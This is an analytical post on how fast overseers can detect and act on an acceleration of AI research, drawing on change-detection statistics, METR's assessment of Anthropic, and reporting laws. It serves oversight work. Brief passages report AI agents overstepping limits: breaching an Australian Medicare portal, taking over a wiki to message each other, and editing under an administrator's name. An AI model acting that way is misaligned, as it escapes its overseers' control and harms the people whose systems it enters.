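Every measurement of AI progress contains some error, so a few high readings may be chance. Overseers who act on the first one will often stop research unnecessarily, while those who wait for certainty use up headroom. Statisticians first studied this trade-off in factories, where inspectors had to notice quickly when a machine began making faulty goods. Their results give the delay that noise alone causes, even if everyone reads and reports the data immediately. The pace of progress at Anthropic appears to have roughly doubled since October 2025, so the theory can now be compared with a real case.

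### How evidence builds up

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each measurement, the observer works out how many times more likely the reading would be if the change had already happened than if it had not. The logarithm of that ratio is the reading's score. The observer adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

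Suppose an indicator normally averages zero, a change would raise the average to one, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one. The score is then the reading minus 0.5. A reading of 1.2 raises the total from zero to 0.7. If the next reading is −0.4, its score of −0.9 would take the total to −0.2, so the observer resets it to zero. Scores average −0.5 before the change, which keeps the total near zero, and +0.5 afterward, which makes it climb.

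If the threshold is ln N, false alarms come at least N checks apart on average. For one false alarm per 100 checks, the threshold is 4.6, which the total reaches about nine checks after the change. For one per 1,000 checks, the threshold is 6.9, which takes about 14 checks to reach. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays detection by only about five more checks.

The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than ln N divided by the average score of a reading after the change. Page's method comes close to this limit, so overseers who want an earlier alarm have to accept more false ones or get better data.

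### How long a change of pace takes to show

A change of pace is harder to spot than a jump because the indicator barely leaves its old trend at first. Let D be the increase in pace (in baseline-years per year), s the standard deviation of the measurement error (in baseline-years), and C the checking interval (in years). Four steps give a rough estimate of the delay.

1. At a time t after the change, progress is D × t ahead of the old trend.
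2. A check at that moment adds (D t)² / (2 s²) to the total, on average.
3. Overseers make 1/C checks a year, so all the checks since the change add up to about D² t³ / (6 s² C).
4. The alarm comes when this total reaches ln N. Solving for t gives

**t = (6 s² C ln N / D²)^(1/3)**

Suppose s is a quarter of a baseline-year and overseers accept one false alarm per 100 months. If the pace doubles, D is 1. With monthly checks, C is 1/12 and N is 100, so the delay is 0.52 years, or 6.3 months. Weekly checks are more than four times as frequent and raise N to about 435, but they cut the delay by only a third, to 4.2 months.

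The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

| Pace after the change | Delay, monthly checks | Baseline-years made meanwhile | Delay, weekly checks | Baseline-years made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 11.6 months | 1.4 | 7.8 months | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 months | 1.0 | 4.2 months | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 months | 1.0 | 2.0 months | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 1.2 | 1.0 month | 0.8 |

Overseers notice a larger acceleration sooner, but AI also makes more progress in each month before they notice, and the two effects nearly cancel out. With monthly checks, AI makes about one baseline-year of progress or more before overseers detect the acceleration, whatever the pace. If the headroom were one baseline-year, counted from when this indicator starts to move, overseers would have practically no time left to respond.

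A stricter threshold adds relatively little delay. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 months instead of one per 100 lengthens the delay in detecting a doubled pace from 6.3 to 7.2 months. This matters when overseers watch many indicators. Five indicators at each of five companies would together produce a false alarm about every four months if each indicator had one per 100 months. Keeping the combined rate to one per 100 months would raise the delay to about 7.5 months.

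These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that overseers know the old trend exactly and know roughly how large a change to look for, that the pace changes once and then stays constant, and that errors are independent. If overseers test the same model with the same benchmarks every week, they repeat most of the same errors and gain little. At a tenfold pace with monthly checks, the alarm would come at the first or second check, so 1.5 months is an average.

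The formula also does not account for a one-time jump, such as from a single unusually good model. To rule that out, overseers have to measure the slope using only data from after the change. With monthly checks and the same error, the 95% margin on the new pace is about ±1.4 after six months and ±0.5 after a year. They may therefore detect a change long before they can tell whether the new pace is 1.5 or 2.

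Analysts who look back over an existing record will also find an apparent break even in a steady trend if they try many possible dates for a change and keep the one that fits best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guarded against this by fitting several kinds of curve and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

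### The case of Anthropic

METR's estimates put the change of pace at Anthropic in October 2025. For most of the following year, outsiders had only fragmentary evidence of it. In May, METR (2026) criticised the evidence in the company's February risk report and asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators.

Public data supported different conclusions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing power, and judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* on 8 July that AI had plausibly more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic. Neither had access to Anthropic's internal results.

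#### The company's threshold and its August report

In July, a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect. It contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and crossing it brings further obligations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
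- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because the threshold uses the word "expects", a company can act on a forecast as well as an observed doubling. If it had to observe the doubling, it would need about a year of data to distinguish a pace of 2 from one of 1.5. Similarly, the word "plausibly" means the company does not need proof that AI is the cause.

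Anthropic's public risk report, which followed in August, put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported on 14 August that the company had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

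In the public report, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR later compared the pace of progress with that of earlier years. Suppose the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, which is METR's rough guess. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's statement could then be correct even though the overall pace had doubled.

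METR still found the public report misleading, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). This supports METR's view that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

More figures became public in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's assessment. The system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave about 1.7. In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. According to Cotra, METR's findings imply that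 Anthropic had already met it.

#### What METR did and found

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw internal test scores, data on training and staffing, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model.

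According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic told METR when most employees had gained access to each unreleased model, so METR could put internal models on the same timeline as public ones.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

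The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny suggests the drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An overseer concerned with the whole industry should take the lower figure seriously. With the error assumed above, monthly checks would take almost a year to detect a pace of 1.4.

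METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration may therefore have begun in October 2025 without self-improvement beginning then. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

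METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions keep the public from checking most of them. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster.

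METR disclosed some pressures on its judgment. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

### Doubts about the size and cause of the acceleration

The data could reflect a one-time jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of Anthropic models, scored far above its predecessors. Mowshowitz concedes that an analyst who looks only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress did not otherwise change. The scores of later, unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

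The difference between a one-time jump in scores and a faster rate of improvement grows with time. On METR's fit, Anthropic's scores rise by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15, so they move about 14 points further above the old trend each year. After six months, a one-time jump of seven points would have put them at the same level. After a year, the jump would still leave them seven points above the old trend, while the faster rate would have put them 14 points above it.

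A jump combined with a steeper slope also fits well. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards that was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put Mythos to use, raised the ratio to 1.69. The author suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. If so, measurements over the whole year understate the current pace and date the change too early.

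The same post lists reasons why even the slope could mislead. The error bars are wide, and people who expect an acceleration may be too ready to see one. Test designers write new benchmarks in response to progress, and companies train their models with benchmarks in mind, so the index may partly reflect how designers and companies respond to each other. Smaller models may also be catching up quickly by training on Mythos's outputs, a gain that would not last.

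Showing that AI caused the acceleration is even harder. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted, two named hiring as a leading factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. According to Brinsa, the company's staff did not agree on AI's share. The 80% figure is therefore a judgment by people who saw better evidence than the public, and no published calculation supports it.

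Benchmark progress may also exaggerate progress in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task AI can complete, extrapolated from benchmarks, with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. At OpenAI, the real length also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This widening gap suggests that benchmarks overstate the gains in ordinary research, whereas a constant gap would be no evidence about acceleration.

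The evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores began to rise faster is fairly strong, since almost every analysis puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one above 1. The evidence that the rate doubled is weaker, and the evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker still.

### What a doubling would imply about researchers

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She used the result to infer, in four steps, how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

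1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because AI's share is uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour.
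3. Researchers would therefore have to be between 2² and 3² times as productive, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold.

Cotra compares this with having every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. That would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people. Redwood Research had earlier thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic even a fourfold gain of this kind.

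In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this closely matches the tenfold estimate. But METR treated these emoji votes as very loose evidence, and people's guesses about such speedups have been badly wrong before.

The estimate also depends heavily on METR's figure. The first three steps give a productivity gain of only 2 to 3 times at a pace of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and 16 to 25 times at a pace of 3, the high end. Both results assume that AI caused the whole acceleration, and they would change if hiring contributed or if experiments matter more than labour.

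Cotra warns that the acceleration could feed on itself, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Yet the fourth step also shows that a doubled pace does not by itself prove that the process can sustain itself. If ideas get harder to find, AI has to keep making researchers more productive just to maintain the doubled pace.

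### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their models by pretraining loss and use the results in common safety standards. He wrote that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

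The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the scores, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

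METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Going from 0.76 to the range that OpenAI describes would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

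This does not mean that AI progress became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and from refining models after pretraining, neither of which this measure captures. The old rate is therefore a very low baseline, and an overseer who watched only pretraining loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

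The break could be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. The company acknowledges that its test sample is small. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The change in tokens came well before 2026, so it could distort the earlier trend but would not explain a steep fall among recent models.

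The record comes from another company and does not depend on benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the acceleration at Anthropic was real. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the published values do not show how much of the fall came from more data or computing power.

### Who knew, and when

The detection delay depends on who has to know about the change for it to count as detected. The table is based on the assumption that the change at Anthropic started in October 2025 and that the pace was 1.9 from then on. The ranges cover a start on any day of that month.

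| Who | When they knew | Time since the change | Baseline-years made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its private risk report | By mid-August 2026 | 9–10 months | 1.5–1.7 |
| METR, from internal data | Between 12 August and 29 October | 9–13 months | 1.5–2.0 |
| The public, from a first figure of at least 1.5 | Late September | 11–12 months | 1.7–1.9 |
| The public, from METR's assessment | 5 November | 12–13 months | 1.9–2.1 |

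The date for Anthropic is an upper limit, because its researchers had scores for each model before anyone outside did, and some may have recognised the change months earlier. Similarly, OpenAI staff could calculate the loss of each new model during training, while the public learned of the February break nine or ten months after it happened.

If the pace did not reach 2 until 2026, as dprkay suspects, the delay in detecting a doubling was shorter than the table's figure. The figures still hold for a smaller acceleration that began in October 2025.

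In the worked example, monthly checks detected a doubling after 6.3 months. An overseer with data of the same quality who had begun checking in October 2025 would have raised an alarm around April 2026, more than six months before METR published. Real data would have been harder to work with, because Anthropic does not finish a new model every month and nobody knew the old trend exactly. But most of the difference arose because METR did not begin its work until nine or ten months after the change. That wait made up more than three-quarters of the time before the public had METR's assessment. METR then took 85 days from its first day at the company to publication, so working twice as fast would have saved only about six weeks.

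## How often to check and how quickly to report

In the year before the public learned of the acceleration at Anthropic, no outside evaluator began a full assessment until most of the year had passed, and better statistics could not have shortened that wait. Detection also depends on how often someone checks, how likely each check is to catch the change, and how long the result takes to arrive.

### The average delay of a scheduled check

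The sensitivity of a check is the chance that it catches a change that has already begun. Four steps give the average delay.

1. The next check comes half an interval after the change on average.
2. That check may miss the change. With a sensitivity of 50%, overseers need two checks on average to catch it, and with 25% they need four. In general, they need 1/sensitivity checks.
3. Every check after the first adds a full interval, so misses add (1/sensitivity − 1) intervals.
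4. Adding the half interval from the first step and the turnaround time of the successful check gives

**detection latency = interval × (1/sensitivity − 1/2) + turnaround time**

The formula assumes that the result goes straight to someone able to act.

Suppose that evaluators check a company every 90 days, catch 70% of changes each time and need 11 weeks to produce a result, about as long as METR took at Anthropic. The average latency is 161 days, with 84 days before a check catches the change and 77 more to produce the result. A cruder automatic check that runs every week, catches only 40% of changes and gives a result in two days has an average latency of 16 days. At a pace multiplier of 2, AI would make about 0.9 baseline-years of progress during the first delay and 0.09 during the second.

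| Interval | Sensitivity | Turnaround time | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 70% | 77 days | 161 days |
| 90 days | 100% | 77 days | 122 days |
| 90 days | 70% | 2 days | 86 days |
| 7 days | 70% | 77 days | 84 days |
| 7 days | 40% | 2 days | 16 days |

Making the quarterly check perfect would shorten the detection delay by 39 days. Reporting results faster or checking weekly would each shorten it by about twice as much, although starting an 11-week assessment every week would mean running eleven at once.

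In unlucky cases, detection takes much longer than average. The weekly check has a 5% chance of missing a change six times in a row, so overseers can be 95% sure of a result only after 44 days. With quarterly checks, reaching the same confidence takes three checks and almost a year.

#### When misses are not independent

The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the change, which is not true of repeated runs of one flawed test. Suppose a weekly test always catches 40% of the possible kinds of acceleration and never catches the other 60%. After a year of weekly checks, overseers would still have missed 60% of accelerations. If the test had the same 40% sensitivity but its misses were independent, overseers would have missed almost none.

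Anthropic's tests of automated research, which Benzinga reported on in August, are saturated, so running them more often would add nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a starker case from safety testing, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

Overseers can reduce this risk by combining checks that fail for different reasons and so are less likely to miss the same changes, such as an automatic count of the computing power AI uses for research and a test on unfamiliar research tasks. Two independent weekly checks, each with a sensitivity of 40%, would together catch 64% of changes each week and cut the average latency from 16 days to about nine.

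Sensitivity also rises as an acceleration moves an indicator further from its old trend. The formula is therefore best for comparing schedules. The earlier calculations on noise give a better idea of how long a gradual change goes undetected.

### Evidence from disease screening

During the COVID-19 pandemic, universities had to choose between accurate tests and frequent ones. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* (Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky, 2020) modelled a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day semester, starting with ten undetected infections. Each infected student could infect 2.5 others, and ten new infections arrived from outside every week. Students who tested positive went into isolation eight hours later.

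The table compares the number of infections in the model with the average delay that the formula above gives for each schedule.

| Screening | Average delay by the formula | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, 70% sensitivity | 1.3 days | 162 |
| Every 2 days, 70% sensitivity | 2.2 days | 243 |
| Every 3 days, 70% sensitivity | 3.1 days | 379 |
| Weekly, 90% sensitivity | 4.6 days | 1,118 |
| Weekly, 70% sensitivity | 6.8 days | 1,840 |
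| Only students with symptoms | – | 4,970 |

Weekly screening with the better test led to three times as many infections as screening every three days with the worse one. It also cost more, at about $2.8 million compared with $1.6 million, because the better test was five times as expensive.

The best schedule depended on how fast the disease spread. When each infected student infected an average of 1.5 others and fewer infections came from outside, weekly screening kept total infections to 188. When each infected 3.5 others and more infections came from outside, almost everyone became infected with weekly screening, and 481 people did even with daily screening. Similarly, a checking interval that suits today's pace of AI research could be too long if research sped up.

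Other models support the emphasis on speed. In *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies. They report that Larremore and colleagues (2021) found testing frequency and the speed of results to matter more than test sensitivity.

This rule has limits. Forde and Ciupe (2021), in *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency*, first compared tests at the same frequency, with a tenth of the population tested each day. With an accurate laboratory test that took five days to return a result, 55% of people caught the disease within half a year. With a less sensitive test that took half a day, 47% did, but with an even faster and less sensitive one, 58% did. Infections fell much further, to as little as 1.2%, when the less sensitive tests were cheap enough to allow more testing. Similarly, a crude indicator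 of AI progress is worth using only if it lets overseers check more often or get results much sooner.

#### False alarms

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. In Paltiel and colleagues' main scenario, the test gave a false positive for 2% of healthy students. Daily screening kept an average of 116 students in isolation, only 21 of whom had the disease. The researchers concluded that avoiding false positives mattered far more than raising sensitivity.

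If each check of an AI company had a 2% chance of a false alarm, quarterly checks would cause a false alarm about every 12 years, and weekly checks would cause about one a year. One false alarm a year is tolerable if it leads only to a second, more careful check, but not if it halts research. The college model also relied on a second test, which cleared healthy students within a day.

#### Overloaded laboratories

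More testing can also make results slower. At the end of April 2020, England began testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential facilities. Skittrall (2021) reports in *SARS-CoV-2 screening* that demand exceeded laboratory capacity and results took longer as samples piled up. Using data from a laboratory in Cambridge, Skittrall modelled the effect of shortening the interval between tests. Shorter intervals prevented more infections until, at one test every five days, the laboratory could no longer keep up and the programme lost much of its effect. In the model, running slightly below capacity worked better than exceeding it.

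In the model, screening prevented 70% of transmission with daily tests, rapid results and full cooperation, but only 7% with weekly tests, realistic laboratory delays and imperfect cooperation. Daily on-site tests, which were less accurate but did not need a laboratory, prevented 25% to 32%.

Screening could even increase transmission, by about 14% compared with no screening, if it reassured people with minor symptoms so much that they all stopped isolating. A reassuring risk report could similarly weaken AI oversight if officials then paid less attention to other warning signs.

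### A target for the whole chain

The 7-1-7 target, which dates from July 2021, gives public health agencies a common standard for how quickly to detect and respond to outbreaks. They should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete the early response within 7 days of notification. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia, the early response consists of seven specific actions, including an initial investigation.

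*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* examined past events in five countries. The median times were 6 days for detection, less than a day for notification and 8 days for response, but only a minority of events met all three targets. Bottlenecks were most common at the local level, including in health facilities, where the first information usually originates.

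*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Where data existed, 85% of events met the detection target, 73% the notification target and 83% the response target. Only 50% met all three, close to the product of the three rates, 52%. A process can therefore miss at least one target half the time even when each step usually meets its own. The true rate of meeting all three may be lower than 50%, because 42% of events lacked the data to judge every step.

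Legal deadlines appear to speed up notification. In the Netherlands, 51% of notifications arrived on time in 2008, the last year of an older law. By 2016–2017, 82% arrived within one working day, according to *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017*. Other improvements over those years may have contributed. The next problem, according to the study, is the delay in identifying a disease, since a reporting deadline has no effect until a doctor or laboratory has found a case.

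### How often companies and evaluators check AI research

No company or government appears to have set a target like 7-1-7 for changes in the pace of AI research. The most regular public check is Anthropic's risk report, which appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report published on 14 August 2026 described the situation as of 15 July, 30 days earlier. Mowshowitz remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

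Outside reviews take longer. METR reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the risk that Anthropic's models pursue harmful aims of their own. It was relatively brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report, but it appeared 67 days after the public version. The review of automated research, for which METR had much more access, took only 16 days longer, so a narrower review is not necessarily much faster.

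By a rough estimate from the formula, reports every six months with a 30-day turnaround would have an average latency of about 121 days, even if every report caught every acceleration. If the public has to wait for an outside review 113 days after the cut-off date, as it did for automated research, the average rises to 204 days, or 1.1 baseline-years at a pace multiplier of 2. Reports every three months would reduce the two averages to about 75 and 158 days.

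Anthropic may learn of a change much sooner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that the company monitors its own research for signs of acceleration. The evidence from this monitoring is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the company checks or how well the monitoring works.

#### Checks before release

Some outside checks are much faster. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the assessment before publication, though METR approved the final version.

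An assessment of this size could serve as the second check after an alarm. If a weekly indicator took 16 days on average to raise the alarm and outside evaluators took two weeks to investigate, overseers would have a confirmed warning after about a month. But METR assessed one model's abilities, which is easier than measuring the pace of a company's research. Two weeks might be enough only if the evaluators already knew the company and its data.

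A check that happens only before a release can also come too late, or never. Anthropic's August report revealed Model 2, a system more capable than Mythos 5 that the company uses only internally. An evaluator who waited for its release would never test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. This would save most of the time evaluators now spend obtaining data and learning how a company works, but it might also make them more dependent on the company.

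#### The capacity of evaluators

Evaluators could become overloaded, as the English laboratories did. METR has worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A team that needs eleven weeks per company can complete four assessments a year. One team would therefore reach each of these five companies only about once a year, and checking them all every quarter would take five teams.

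The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This is METR's update on the capabilities of public models for the fourth quarter of 2026, published on 20 November. If each assessment takes longer as models improve, evaluators will fall behind fastest during an acceleration unless they can automate part of their work.

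### What companies have to report by law

Laws in the United States set much shorter deadlines, but mostly for incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

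A doubling in the pace of research is not by itself an incident under either law. SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to report it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer would have to include faster research only if it considered this a catastrophic risk, and the law prescribes no way of measuring the pace of research.

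Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could cover the pace of research indirectly, by checking whether a company applied its own safety thresholds correctly. But with one audit a year, the average wait for the next audit would be six months. Research moving at twice the baseline pace would make a year's worth of baseline progress in that time.

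The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. Companies that sign it also agree to consider whether a model can automate AI research, and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These provisions concern what a model can do and do not require a company to report how much faster its research has become.

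Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include regular measurements of pace, but nothing announced by early December commits the companies to such measurements.

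| Rule | Timing | Does it cover a change of pace? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| SB 53, internal use | Every three months, or as the company chooses | Only if the company assesses it as a catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois audits | Every year, from 2028 | Possibly, through the company's own thresholds |
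| EU code, incidents | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code, model reports | At least every six months for the most capable models | Only a model's ability to automate research |
| White House accord | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | No announced requirement |
| Anthropic's own policy | Risk reports every three to six months | Yes |

Anthropic's policy is the only entry with a threshold for the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote the threshold, can change it, and decides when the company has crossed it. In March 2025, METR recommended that the US government measure how far leading AI developers had automated their research, but no federal rule yet requires this.

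An effective rule would have to set a checking interval as well as a new reporting deadline. A deadline alone could speed up reports of what companies already know, as in the Netherlands, but a company that rarely measured its pace would rarely have anything to report.

### How long disclosures have taken

Companies can wait months before telling the people affected by an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

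In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages while solving tasks. On 26 May, they began to make some of their edits under an administrator's name. The public heard about it in early September, but *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known for many months. By 16 October, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. The May and June cases were therefore published at most about three and a half to five and a half months after the misbehaviour.

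These delays are several times longer than the deadlines in the new laws, although the laws might not have applied. They define a critical incident narrowly, and reports go to state agencies rather than to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

Sometimes a company does not know it has a problem to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran these exchanges for eleven months without noticing that the filters that should block help with biological weapons were off. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference during that time, because the 72 hours would have started only when someone discovered the problem.

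News of an acceleration could spread even more slowly than news of these incidents, because the victim of a breach may notice and complain, while faster research leaves no obvious trace outside the company.

#### Public and confidential reports

METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies should publish the evidence behind their risk assessments. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI systems escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. Confidence about the level of risk is hard to justify even a few months ahead. If only a few people see the evidence, others cannot improve the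 methods or develop common standards.

Publication would also make repeated misses less likely. A company and its chosen evaluator may rely on the same data and assumptions, so a second check by either might miss what the first one missed. Outside researchers with different methods are more likely to notice it. The main objection is that the details could help competitors, which is Anthropic's reason for its redactions.

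Confidential reports to a government can be faster than public ones, since nobody has to agree on redactions first. A company could send officials its latest estimate of pace within a day of calculating it and publish the supporting evidence later, so that independent researchers could still look for errors the company missed.

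## What can be done after an alarm and how long it takes

An early alarm helps only if someone can act on it. Staff at an AI company could stop a single experiment within hours, but an international agreement could take years. The table lists seven actions that could slow automated research and how long each might take. Each time is measured from when the person or body in charge hears the alarm to when the action takes effect. The times are rough estimates because companies and governments have little experience with such actions.

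| Action | Who decides | What must exist beforehand | Estimated time if prepared | Estimated time if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop particular experiments | Research or security staff | A record of what AI agents are running, and an off switch they cannot alter | Hours | Days |
| Cut computing power for AI-run research | Company management | Computing power sorted by purpose | 1–3 days | 2–4 weeks |
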